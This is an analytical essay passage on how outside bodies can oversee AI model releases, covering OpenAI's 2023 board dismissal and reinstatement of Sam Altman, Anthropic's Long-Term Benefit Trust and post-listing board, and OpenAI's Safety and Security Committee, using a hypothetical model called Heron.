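Altman denies any dishonesty. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he spoke of "misunderstandings" and testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board. Some of the complaints may well have had innocent causes, and the witnesses against him have their own decisions to defend. Still, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all described Altman as someone whose word they could not rely on, even though Murati had worked for his return. There is good evidence that the directors had lost trust in what Altman told them about safety, but little that any particular release was dangerous.

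### From the vote to the return

In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman that they had asked him to write. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He sent it in a form that would disappear after reading. He did not show it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down.

Relations were also bad because Toner had co-written a paper that criticised the hype around ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for delaying its own chatbot. The Decoder relays reports that Altman then tried to have her removed from the board by playing the directors off against each other. Sutskever testified that he thought publishing the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported her removal.

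**Thursday, 16 November.** Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman and to make Murati interim chief executive. They told her that evening.

On Friday, 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had fired him. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article that draws on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. The board said in a short public statement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft heard only minutes before everyone else. The board also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned from the company within hours, as did three senior researchers.

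On Saturday, 18 November, an internal memo from OpenAI's chief operating officer assured staff that the board had not acted "in response to malfeasance", which must have made the dismissal harder to understand. Altman was back at his house in San Francisco, running what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile" (quoted in a New Yorker article that Zvi discusses in *OpenAI #16*). McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

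Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, and he disagreed. A company lawyer also pressured Toner, arguing that the directors would breach their duties if the company fell apart. She answered that their duty was to the mission. In an interview that Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, she called the lawyer's pressure an intimidation tactic. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. By Sutskever's account, the other directors were far more open to this than he was, but the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles.

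On Sunday, 19 November, Altman came to the office to negotiate, and Murati was trying to bring him back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Around midnight, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would join his company to lead a new AI research team.

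On Monday, 20 November, employees published a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had dismissed Altman three days before, also signed. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

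Staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead the following February, after Altman's return.

Late on Tuesday, 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement. Altman would return as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman would sit on the board for now, and there would be an investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat.

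### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary on 8 March 2024, and Altman rejoined the board the same day.

The lawyers concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted quickly and had not warned important partners, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond.

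The first of these findings about the board's conduct matters most for the question of legal power. A board with broad discretion does not need to prove misconduct before it dismisses a chief executive, and WilmerHale accepted that this board had acted within its rights. That Altman's conduct did not *require* removal is a much weaker point in his favour than it may seem, because a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive even when it could also have kept him.

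The finding about product safety is harder to assess. It fits what Shear wrote after taking the job, that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety", as quoted in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. But PYMNTS reported that Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. OpenAI responded by pointing to the review. Both accounts can be right, since the directors may have had no objection to any one product and still have decided that they could not oversee safety under a chief executive whose reports they did not believe.

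OpenAI released only the summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the complaints about GPT-4. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the affair was the firm's failure, as she saw it, to tell the public what really happened. She is hardly a neutral witness, as she is the mother of four of Musk's children. The directors who commissioned the review had joined the board under the deal that restored Altman, which could raise doubts about their independence. Sutskever, who had no obvious reason to protect them, said he knew of nothing to make him doubt it.

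### Whether staff and Microsoft could overrule the vote

One explanation of the reversal is the Harvard chapter's point that staff and suppliers can leave. The directors reinstated Altman themselves, without being overruled by a court or outvoted by shareholders, because if the staff had left, OpenAI would have had little except its model weights and a large computing bill.

Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable. It supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to use its technology, so the staff could have continued much the same work at Microsoft. Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised them roles at matching pay. Nadella said during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Zilis testified that she found the remark terrifying because she took it to mean complete control.

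The threat was also well suited to a board with this mission. Toner was apparently willing to see the company fail if its mission required it, so a threat of bankruptcy alone might not have moved her. But if the staff had gone to Microsoft, they would have built the same models at a company with ordinary shareholders and no nonprofit above it, and humanity would have gained nothing. Even a director with no interest in profit therefore had a good reason to give in, and it is hard to see what legal right would have changed this.

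This explanation accounts for the speed of the reversal and for Sutskever's change of mind. It also accounts for the conduct of Murati, who had serious complaints about Altman but testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him. In June 2026 she repeated that the company would probably have broken up if she had not acted.

Employees' ability to leave does not explain why nearly everyone took the same side, because employees can leave any company and boards often replace chief executives without a revolt. The pending share sale is part of the explanation, and loyalty to Altman is surely another part, but no one can tell from the signatures how much each mattered.

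It is also unknown how many employees would have left. Signing carried little risk, particularly once most colleagues had signed, and nobody had to resign unless the directors held out. The 700 signatures are better evidence of how many people wanted Altman back than of how many would have moved to Microsoft. But the directors could not safely assume the employees would stay. If even a third of the staff had gone, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people in a week, probably including many of those who were hardest to replace.

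### Whether better preparation would have helped

Sutskever's testimony is the best evidence that the directors were partly responsible for what happened to them. He testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. His memo named several people who could confirm its claims, but he did not speak to them and recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. On that assumption, they would not have needed an explanation, and the directors had none ready.

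The directors also chose an interim chief executive, Murati, who wanted Altman back. They gave her one evening's notice and apparently did not make sure that she would support them. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, had its candidates ready. Toner later described Murati as waiting to see which side would win, without realising that she was the one who would decide it. If Murati had told the staff on Friday afternoon what she later said under oath, the weekend might have gone very differently.

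Employees got one vague sentence about candour and then a memo that ruled out malfeasance. The directors could have published an example, such as the claim that the committee had approved three enhancements when it had approved one. Murati complained that the directors had not followed "a process that could be trusted" or been transparent about their reasons.

According to Toner, whose account Lawler covered in *Former OpenAI board member explains why they fired Sam Altman*, the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine the board as soon as he suspected anything. What he organised from his house in a weekend suggests that this fear was reasonable. Anyone the directors consulted could have warned him. But secrecy was useful only until Friday's call, after which Altman knew everything that mattered. Continued silence then hurt mainly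 the directors, although they may have wanted to protect employees who had confided in them.

Bad preparation explains the confusion, the change of interim chief executives and the staff's belief that the board had acted for no good reason, but it explains less of the outcome. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, so she did not need a better explanation, yet she was still the first to sign the letter. A well-prepared board would still have faced a supplier, Microsoft, that had a licence to OpenAI's technology and was offering jobs to its staff, as well as employees who were waiting to sell their shares. It would probably have kept more of the staff on its side, but it is unclear whether it would have kept enough to change the outcome.

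A board cannot easily fix this by preparing more, because the preparation could alert the chief executive. A proper investigation involves interviewing people who work for him, and lining up a successor and reassuring the main supplier involves telling people who may want him to stay. An outside body that wants to keep dismissal as a real option would need to do much of this work years before it wants to dismiss anyone, for instance by getting to know senior staff and keeping a list of possible successors.

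### What the directors got in return

The directors won some concessions in the reversal. The employees had demanded that the whole board resign and that Altman and Brockman return. The directors kept D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman and Brockman off it, and obtained an outside investigation of Altman. These terms suggest that the directors still had some bargaining power. Their resignations were valuable because only they could lawfully choose their replacements, and a long standoff would have hurt everyone.

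Most of what they won did not last. Altman rejoined the board 112 days after his dismissal, and the new board expressed full confidence in him when the investigation ended. Taylor, the new chair, was a respected outsider, but he was also one of two people the employees' letter had suggested as directors, so the staff had a say in who would supervise their chief executive.

The new board also had less expertise in AI safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that its members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. She resigned after the company told her that it would dissolve her team, which prepared for the risks of very advanced AI. The people most likely to object to such a decision were no longer on the board, though it would be unfair to blame the crisis for every later decision about safety staff.

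A more lasting result may be that everyone learned how weak the arrangement was. One person quoted in the Wired article on Altman's return said that if the nonprofit board was powerless, exposing this was probably a good thing. Toner and McCauley themselves argued in a 2024 article for The Economist, summarised in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), that OpenAI's experiment in governing itself was not enough without regulation. OpenAI also set up a safety committee in May 2024, though nobody has shown that it did so because of the dismissal.

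The view that the board won something therefore fits the terms of the deal better than it fits what followed. The directors used their remaining power to secure conditions that depended on their successors, then lost any say in how those successors would apply them.

### What the crisis shows about releases

The remaining possibility is that the events of November 2023 are weak evidence about whether an outside body can stop a model, because none of the directors was trying to stop one. The launch closest to the crisis was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced on 6 November at its first developer conference. Altman was the main speaker, and days later the company paused new subscriptions to its paid chatbot because demand exceeded capacity (Fortune, 2023). The directors did not order OpenAI to withdraw the model, and ChatGPT stayed online throughout the five-day crisis, during which OpenAI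 had three different chief executives.

This is true of the dismissal itself. WilmerHale's findings and Shear's statement support it, as does Toner's account of a loss of trust and a "pattern of behavior" rather than one decision. But it leaves out the complaints about safety approvals. Those complaints were about who tells the board what before a model is released, and they were among the reasons the directors had stopped believing Altman.

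A delay might also have met much less resistance than the dismissal. Suppose the same board had learned of Heron on day 38 and told Altman to hold it back for six weeks. Employees would have kept their leader and Microsoft its partner, and engineers could have examined and debated the reason for the order. Staff who had joined OpenAI because they worried about dangerous AI might even have welcomed the delay. The revolt over Altman is therefore weak evidence that employees would revolt over a late product, unless the delay threatened something as large as the share sale.

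But an order to delay still depends on the threat of dismissal. Before November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive might have believed that threat. Afterwards he had good reason to think the staff and Microsoft would bring him back, at least if the board acted alone and could not explain its decision. He could have taken that into account when deciding whether to obey.

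## The power to choose directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. Anthropic's seven co-founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a power that works more slowly. The Trust elects and removes directors, who hold all the powers of an ordinary board, but it cannot itself dismiss a manager or block a model. Formally, it fills a majority of the seats. Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, however, it appears to choose only three of the seven directors freely, one fewer than it would need to stop a launch.

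### How the Trust works

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the documents for a funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. The Trust that replaced it has the same purpose as the company, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic says the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company balances this purpose, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stockholders' financial interests. A trustee who cared only about safety and gave no weight to investors would therefore arguably be breaking the Trust's terms.

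Anthropic designed the Trust to deal with extreme events and long-range issues, not to rule on individual launches. It wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Their work would include making sure that the company's leaders had reasons to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first. Ordinary strategy clearly includes routine launches but not the launch of a model that could help someone build a weapon. The distinction is harder to apply when managers think a launch is routine and the trustees disagree.

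Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms. Morley and colleagues say that the short terms make the trustees re-evaluate each other often. They also mean that a trustee who annoys the other four can lose the seat within a year. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but need not follow them. This process seems unlikely to produce trustees whom the company's leaders strongly dislike.

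The trustees own no stock in Anthropic, and shareholders cannot vote them out, so the Trust largely fits the definition of an insulated body. Its voting power comes from the Class T share, which also entitles it to advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong forum post that examines the company's charter as it stood before the listing, gives as examples the transfer of a majority of the shares and the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

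The rule in the second example probably covers handing the model's weights to another organisation, rather than releasing the model to customers. If Anthropic sells access to Heron through an app, the model stays on servers that the company uses and nobody else receives it. Even when the weights are handed over, the Trust has a right to know in advance but no right to refuse. If the trustees dislike the plan, they must get the directors to stop it.

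Before the listing, it was also unclear how freely the Trust could use its votes. The charter referred to a "Voting Agreement" to which the Trust seems to be a party, but neither this agreement nor the trust agreement was public. As loops points out, the Voting Agreement could have required the Trust to choose directors in certain ways. There is no evidence that it did, but outsiders could not rule it out.

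### The trustees and the directors they chose

The first trustees, whom Anthropic announced in September 2023, were:

- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the Trust
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under control
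- Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity

Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined in June 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, followed in January 2026. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined on 9 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist and former dean of science at Harvard. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* dates the announcement to 21 October, five days before Anthropic published its prospectus.

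The trustees are distinguished, but the Trust's expertise has shifted away from technical AI safety. Christiano had spent his career in that field, while Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs made theirs in others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Safety expertise matters less for choosing directors than it would for judging models, since Bernanke can presumably recognize a capable director. But trustees who want to object to Heron must first understand what is wrong with it, and they will depend heavily on advisers to do so.

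The Trust was meant to elect one of the five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It would elect a majority within four years in any event. According to a 2024 press report quoted in a comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, the second seat was due that July and the third that November.

The trustees took much longer than that to fill the seats:

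| Director | Background | Joined the board |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Software entrepreneur | May 2024 (left May 2026) |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | February 2026 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis | April 2026 |

Anthropic's announcement did not say who had elected Liddell, but loops infers by elimination that it was the Trust. On that reading, the Trust had one director on the board in November 2024, when it should have been able to elect three. The third joined fifteen months later. By then the board was growing to seven seats, so a majority required a fourth Trust appointee, and Narasimhan joined in April 2026. About five weeks later Kreps stepped down, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. The Trust's appointees had therefore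 been a majority of the sitting directors for only about five weeks in almost two years.

loops was right to press the Trust to fill the vacancy, because the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. With three of the Trust's directors and three others on the board, he had the deciding vote if the two groups disagreed. The trustees may have had good reasons to take their time. A careless choice could do more damage than an empty seat, and it must be hard to find an experienced executive with no conflict of interest when Anthropic sells to nearly every industry. They may also have trusted the founders and seen no urgency.

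### The board after the listing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares. The public holds Class A shares, the founders hold the Class F share, and the Trust holds the Class T share. Class N shares, held mainly by business partners, normally carry no votes. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic rights and vote only on certain limited matters. One of those matters may be important, because Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

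The Class F share has 50.1% of the vote for the directors whom the Trust does not elect, so whoever controls it can fill those seats. The founders decide by majority how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each continuing founder has one vote, so any four of the seven can choose three directors. If two founders left, any three of the remaining five could do so. This spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, where Elon Musk dominates the vote, although seven people who have worked together for years may rarely vote against each other.

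Press reports seem to disagree about the other four seats. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) refers to the Trust's four appointments. But according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-written rewrite of a CTV News story, the Trust elects only three directors directly and nominates a seventh, who cannot join or be removed from the board without the consent of its nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee.

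The two accounts probably describe the same arrangement, in which the Trust fills three of its four seats as it likes and needs the founders' agreement for the fourth. The cover of the prospectus says that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Four of seven is a majority, and the word "generally" leaves room for an exception. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that a founder-controlled committee can help overrule one of the Trust's four appointments, which fits the account of a seventh director who needs consent.

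Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, which normally requires independent directors on the committee that handles nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee. The exemption therefore lets a founder sit on the committee that limits the Trust's control of the board.

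In an ordinary company, a majority of the directors could change the committee's members. Three directors are not a majority on a board of seven, so the Trust may need the seventh director's vote to reduce the founders' control over the seventh seat.

Fried said that these changes "watered down" the Trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. He is right as long as the founders and the trustees agree, as they mostly seem to have done. Choosing the seventh director jointly also makes it less likely that five trustees who answer to nobody could take over a company worth more than $1 trillion. But if the two sides disagree about a launch, the Trust has three reliable votes, where it used to have a right to four.

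Investors seem unconcerned about this arrangement. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, and few of their questions were about governance. They probably do not expect the Trust to cost them much money, though they may have already read the prospectus closely.

The arrangement will change again when most of the founders have left and the Class F share disappears. The directors will then split into three groups of similar size and serve staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on. Whether it can depends partly on Delaware law, under which stockholders can remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. If this default applied to the Trust's directors, the trustees could not remove one just for supporting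 a dangerous launch and would have to wait up to three years for the director's term to end.

### Stopping Heron when management wants to launch

Suppose Heron is Anthropic's model. On day 27 the chief executive decides to launch it on day 42. The trustees hear about the decision in a briefing on day 28 and think the model is too dangerous to launch. The three directors whom the founders elected support the launch.

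If the directors the Trust chose agree with the trustees, a halt takes two votes. First, at least three of the five trustees must vote to object, assuming a simple majority is enough. They then take their case to the board, where at least four of the seven directors must vote to order a delay. The chief executive has to pass on the order, and engineers have to carry it out. A board can meet by video at short notice, so Heron could be on hold by about day 32.

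The seventh director usually determines the result:

| The Trust's three directors | Seventh director | Votes for delay and launch | Result | What the Trust can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All want a delay | Wants a delay | 4 to 3 | Heron stops | Nothing needed |
| All want a delay | Wants to launch | 3 to 4 | Heron launches | Ask the nominating committee to accept a replacement |
| All want a delay | Seat empty | 3 to 3 | Heron launches | Nominate someone the committee will accept |
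| Two want a delay, one wants to launch | Wants a delay | 3 to 4 | Heron launches | Replace the director who disagreed |

In the second case, the trustees have used all the votes they control and lost. They can keep arguing, or they can ask the nominating committee to help remove a director who has just voted with the founders, though the committee has no obvious reason to agree.

An empty seat is almost as bad. Before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie, and in this case he wants to launch. Even if that rule no longer applies, a tied motion fails and the launch goes ahead. If Anthropic's rules instead required the board to approve each release of a dangerous model, the founders' side would need four votes to launch Heron, and the Trust's three directors could hold it back if no one could break a tie. Anthropic could therefore make the Trust considerably more powerful without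 adding a seat, by changing which side needs a majority.

The last case shows appointment power working as its designers intended, but slowly. The trustees vote to replace the director who disagreed, and then the board votes again. Removing him without electing a successor is not enough, because that leaves the board split three to three. The trustees have two weeks to find a replacement. When Kreps left, his seat stayed empty for at least 138 days, more than three times as long as Heron took to go from training to launch. Nobody was trying to stop a model during those months, and the trustees would surely move faster in an emergency, but they would still need candidates ready, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation had.

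The new director must also be willing to vote for a delay. If he joined on day 38, for example, he would have four days to read test results that the other directors had discussed for weeks. He has no duty to do what the trustees want. A conscientious person might well conclude that he does not know enough to overrule the chief executive.

If Dario Amodei refused a valid order, the board would have to dismiss him, which takes another four votes. His sister chairs the board. The other founders could leave with him, and many employees might follow, as OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Sam Altman. The Trust would be relying on the power to dismiss a chief executive, which failed at OpenAI, and it would have to go through more steps to use it.

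The board's safety and risk committee could be a much quicker way to stop Heron. Its members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, both apparently chosen by the Trust. If the board authorised the committee to hold back a release, as Delaware law allows, these two could do so in an afternoon. The Standard names the members but mentions no such power. A majority of the board could later revoke the power, so the seventh director would still matter, but the founders would have to revoke it openly before they could launch.

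### Who approves a release under Anthropic's own policy

The trustees also have a role before any of these votes, under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for models with dangerous capabilities. In the version the company adopted in October 2024, staff wrote one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, then decided whether to go ahead. The officer at the time of adoption was Jared Kaplan, another co-founder. If the two decided to go ahead, they first had to share their decision and the reports with the board and the Trust.

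This gave the trustees a chance to object in time, which OpenAI's directors did not have with ChatGPT. But neither the board nor the Trust had to agree. The policy also set no minimum notice period before launch, so managers could have told the trustees on day 41 and still complied.

Until early 2026 the trustees could point to a firm commitment by Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a dangerous model. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that commitment so that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Rivals might release similar models anyway, which is a serious argument for the change. But the commitment now depends on how dangerous managers think the model is and how large they think the company's lead is, and they have reasons to underestimate both.

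The change probably weakened the Trust as well. Under the old promise, trustees who objected to Heron could argue that its safeguards were inadequate and that the company had already said what it would do in that case. Now they must also show that Anthropic is far enough ahead to pause, a question managers know far more about than trustees do.

Under the policy then in force, the board approved amendments after consulting the Trust, so the trustees' only formal role in the change was to be consulted. Nobody outside the company seems to know what they advised. The trustees had chosen Kreps, Hastings and Liddell (who had joined that month), but these three were only half of the six sitting directors and could not have outvoted the others.

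The trustees could still have objected afterwards by replacing directors who had voted for the change. Hastings and Liddell stayed, and Kreps left three months later, apparently for other reasons. Either the trustees accepted the argument about competitors or they did not think the change was worth opposing. The difference matters little for judging the Trust's power, because either way the company relaxed its main safety promise without visible resistance from the body meant to hold it to its mission.

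Later that spring, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust the briefings and the say over outside reviews in return. The Trust approves the choice of reviewer, which is the nearest thing it has to an approval right, but it does not approve model launches. This power could be quite valuable because a reviewer the trustees have approved can tell them what managers left out, whereas OpenAI's directors depended on Altman's word about safety approvals. However, a review takes time, and the company does not have to hold a model back until the reviewer has finished.

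These rights are consistent with Anthropic's announcement of Cuéllar's appointment, in which it described the Trust as a body that selects directors and advises the board and management. Six months later, when announcing Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic went further and wrote that the Trust provides a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. This description is fair only if it means a check through the directors, since the Trust's direct role in deployment is limited to being informed and giving advice.

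### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's most cautious release decision to date offers a chance to see whether the advice matters. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and organisations, many of which maintain widely used software. They could use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public in the meantime, which is roughly what the Trust's supporters would hope to see.

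There is little evidence that the Trust influenced the decision to restrict the model. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, gave some of the credit to agreement between the trustees and the founders, but that agreement doesn't show that the trustees affected the outcome. If the founders already wanted to restrict the model, they would have done so even if the trustees had disagreed or the Trust had not existed.

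The timing also makes it unlikely that the Trust forced the decision. Anthropic announced the restrictions in early April, before Narasimhan joined the board in the middle of the month. The Trust's directors were probably still half of the board then, so they could not have outvoted the founders' side.

The trustees may have had influence that was never made public. According to CNA, the Trust advises the company's leaders on major decisions involving AI risks, and the Mythos release was certainly one. A trustee could have raised a doubt in a briefing and changed somebody's mind, or managers could have proposed a restricted release because they expected the trustees to object to a general one. Good oversight often works this way, and it is very hard to see from outside. Only meeting minutes or a participant's account could show that it happened here, and neither the trustees nor the company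 appears to have published either.

By the time Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale in June, Kreps had left, so the Trust's directors again made up only half of the board. The trustees may have thought, perhaps correctly, that the added safeguards were sufficient. The founders would probably have made both decisions the same way on their own. A better test of the Trust would be a model that the founders wanted to launch and the trustees did not, but no such case has become public.

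## The power to halt a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can itself order a halt to a release, even if the model has passed the company's own tests. No other outside body at OpenAI or Anthropic has such direct power over releases. Anthropic's trustees, for example, would need four directors to vote with them to stop Heron. The SSC's chair has testified that the committee has delayed models. But OpenAI has not published the documents that define the committee's power, and its part in the company's two biggest release decisions of 2026 is unknown.

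### How the committee separated from management

OpenAI's board set up the committee on 28 May 2024, six months after the crisis over Sam Altman. Bret Taylor chaired it, alongside Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman himself. It had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). It was therefore an advisory body, and one of its four members was the chief executive whose projects it was supposed to review. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) described Altman as leading a replacement for the safety team he had dismantled weeks earlier. Taylor was formally in charge, but it was fair to doubt that the committee would overrule Altman.

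Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. OpenAI then added Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies the safety and robustness of AI models. Altman was still a member when Kolter joined.

He left in September 2024, and Kolter became chair. On 15 September the nonprofit's directors set out the committee's authority in a unanimous written consent. A year later the committee had four members, all OpenAI directors, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). The two besides Kolter and Nakasone were apparently D'Angelo and Seligman. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. The committee therefore has five members if nobody has left, though no current list seems to be public. According to the advocacy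 site OpenAI Report Card, only Kolter and Christiano are not on the company's own board.

Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's proceedings are confidential. He later testified that it holds a "final review" of models and can ask for more data beforehand. It is not known how often the committee meets or how many members must agree to stop a model. If a simple majority is enough, three of five members could stop one.

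Kolter said the October 2025 restructuring largely confirmed the powers the committee already had. Those powers matter more now because the nonprofit has lost most of its others. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit's board could simply have ordered a delay. Now it appoints and can remove the company's directors, but the only operational decisions it can overrule are those on safety and security.

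### Four paragraphs of the agreement with California

The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI recorded the terms of the restructuring in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025. Delaware obtained very similar commitments. Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the California text relate to releases.

**Paragraph 8** contains the *mission-only rule*, under which the charter of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company, must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On these issues, the rule replaces the balancing that directors of a public benefit corporation normally do. If Heron's launch came before OpenAI Group's board, the directors could not consider the $2 billion in profit that a delay would cost, but they could consider what the public would lose by waiting, because the mission is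 to benefit all of humanity.

The rule binds directors, though, and executives make most release decisions. Directors can also consider revenue if they think it serves the mission. A director who thinks humanity is safer with OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals can vote to launch Heron because the revenue will pay for the next model. He may be right, and a court could hardly tell his reasoning from concern for stockholders. The rule is probably most useful to a cautious director, who can cite it if stockholders complain about lost sales.

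A rule that refers directors to the mission also depends on how the mission is worded. The nonprofit's tax filing for 2024 dropped "safely" from its mission statement, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability noticed in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. This probably makes little legal difference, because the agreement refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax filing. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission in the certificate as including the safe development and distribution of the technology.

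Paragraph 9 makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit, not of the company. The committee keeps the authority the directors gave it in September 2024, including oversight of safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". The nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.

It is unclear what "effective" means here. The contract may give the committee a true approval right or only a power to object, under which Heron goes ahead unless the committee acts. The right must be consistent with practice before the restructuring, but OpenAI had not published that practice either. A few days after the agreement, Kolter described the right as an ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which sounds more like a power to object.

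Paragraph 10 concerns the chair, who must be a director of the nonprofit and not of the company. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the materials its directors regularly receive, and any additional information they are given on safety and security. Someone without a duty to stockholders can therefore hear the company's directors discuss a launch. But his right covers only what reaches the board, and OpenAI did not tell the board about ChatGPT before launching it in 2022.

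Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can halt a release that the company's own thresholds would allow, so the committee does not have to show that managers broke a rule. It can also ask for milder measures, such as two more weeks of tests or a release to selected customers only. These disrupt the company less, so the committee can use them more often. The paragraph mentions releases but not use inside the company. The committee also oversees development, but it is unclear whether it could forbid staff to use Heron before launch.

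### What counts as "safety and security"

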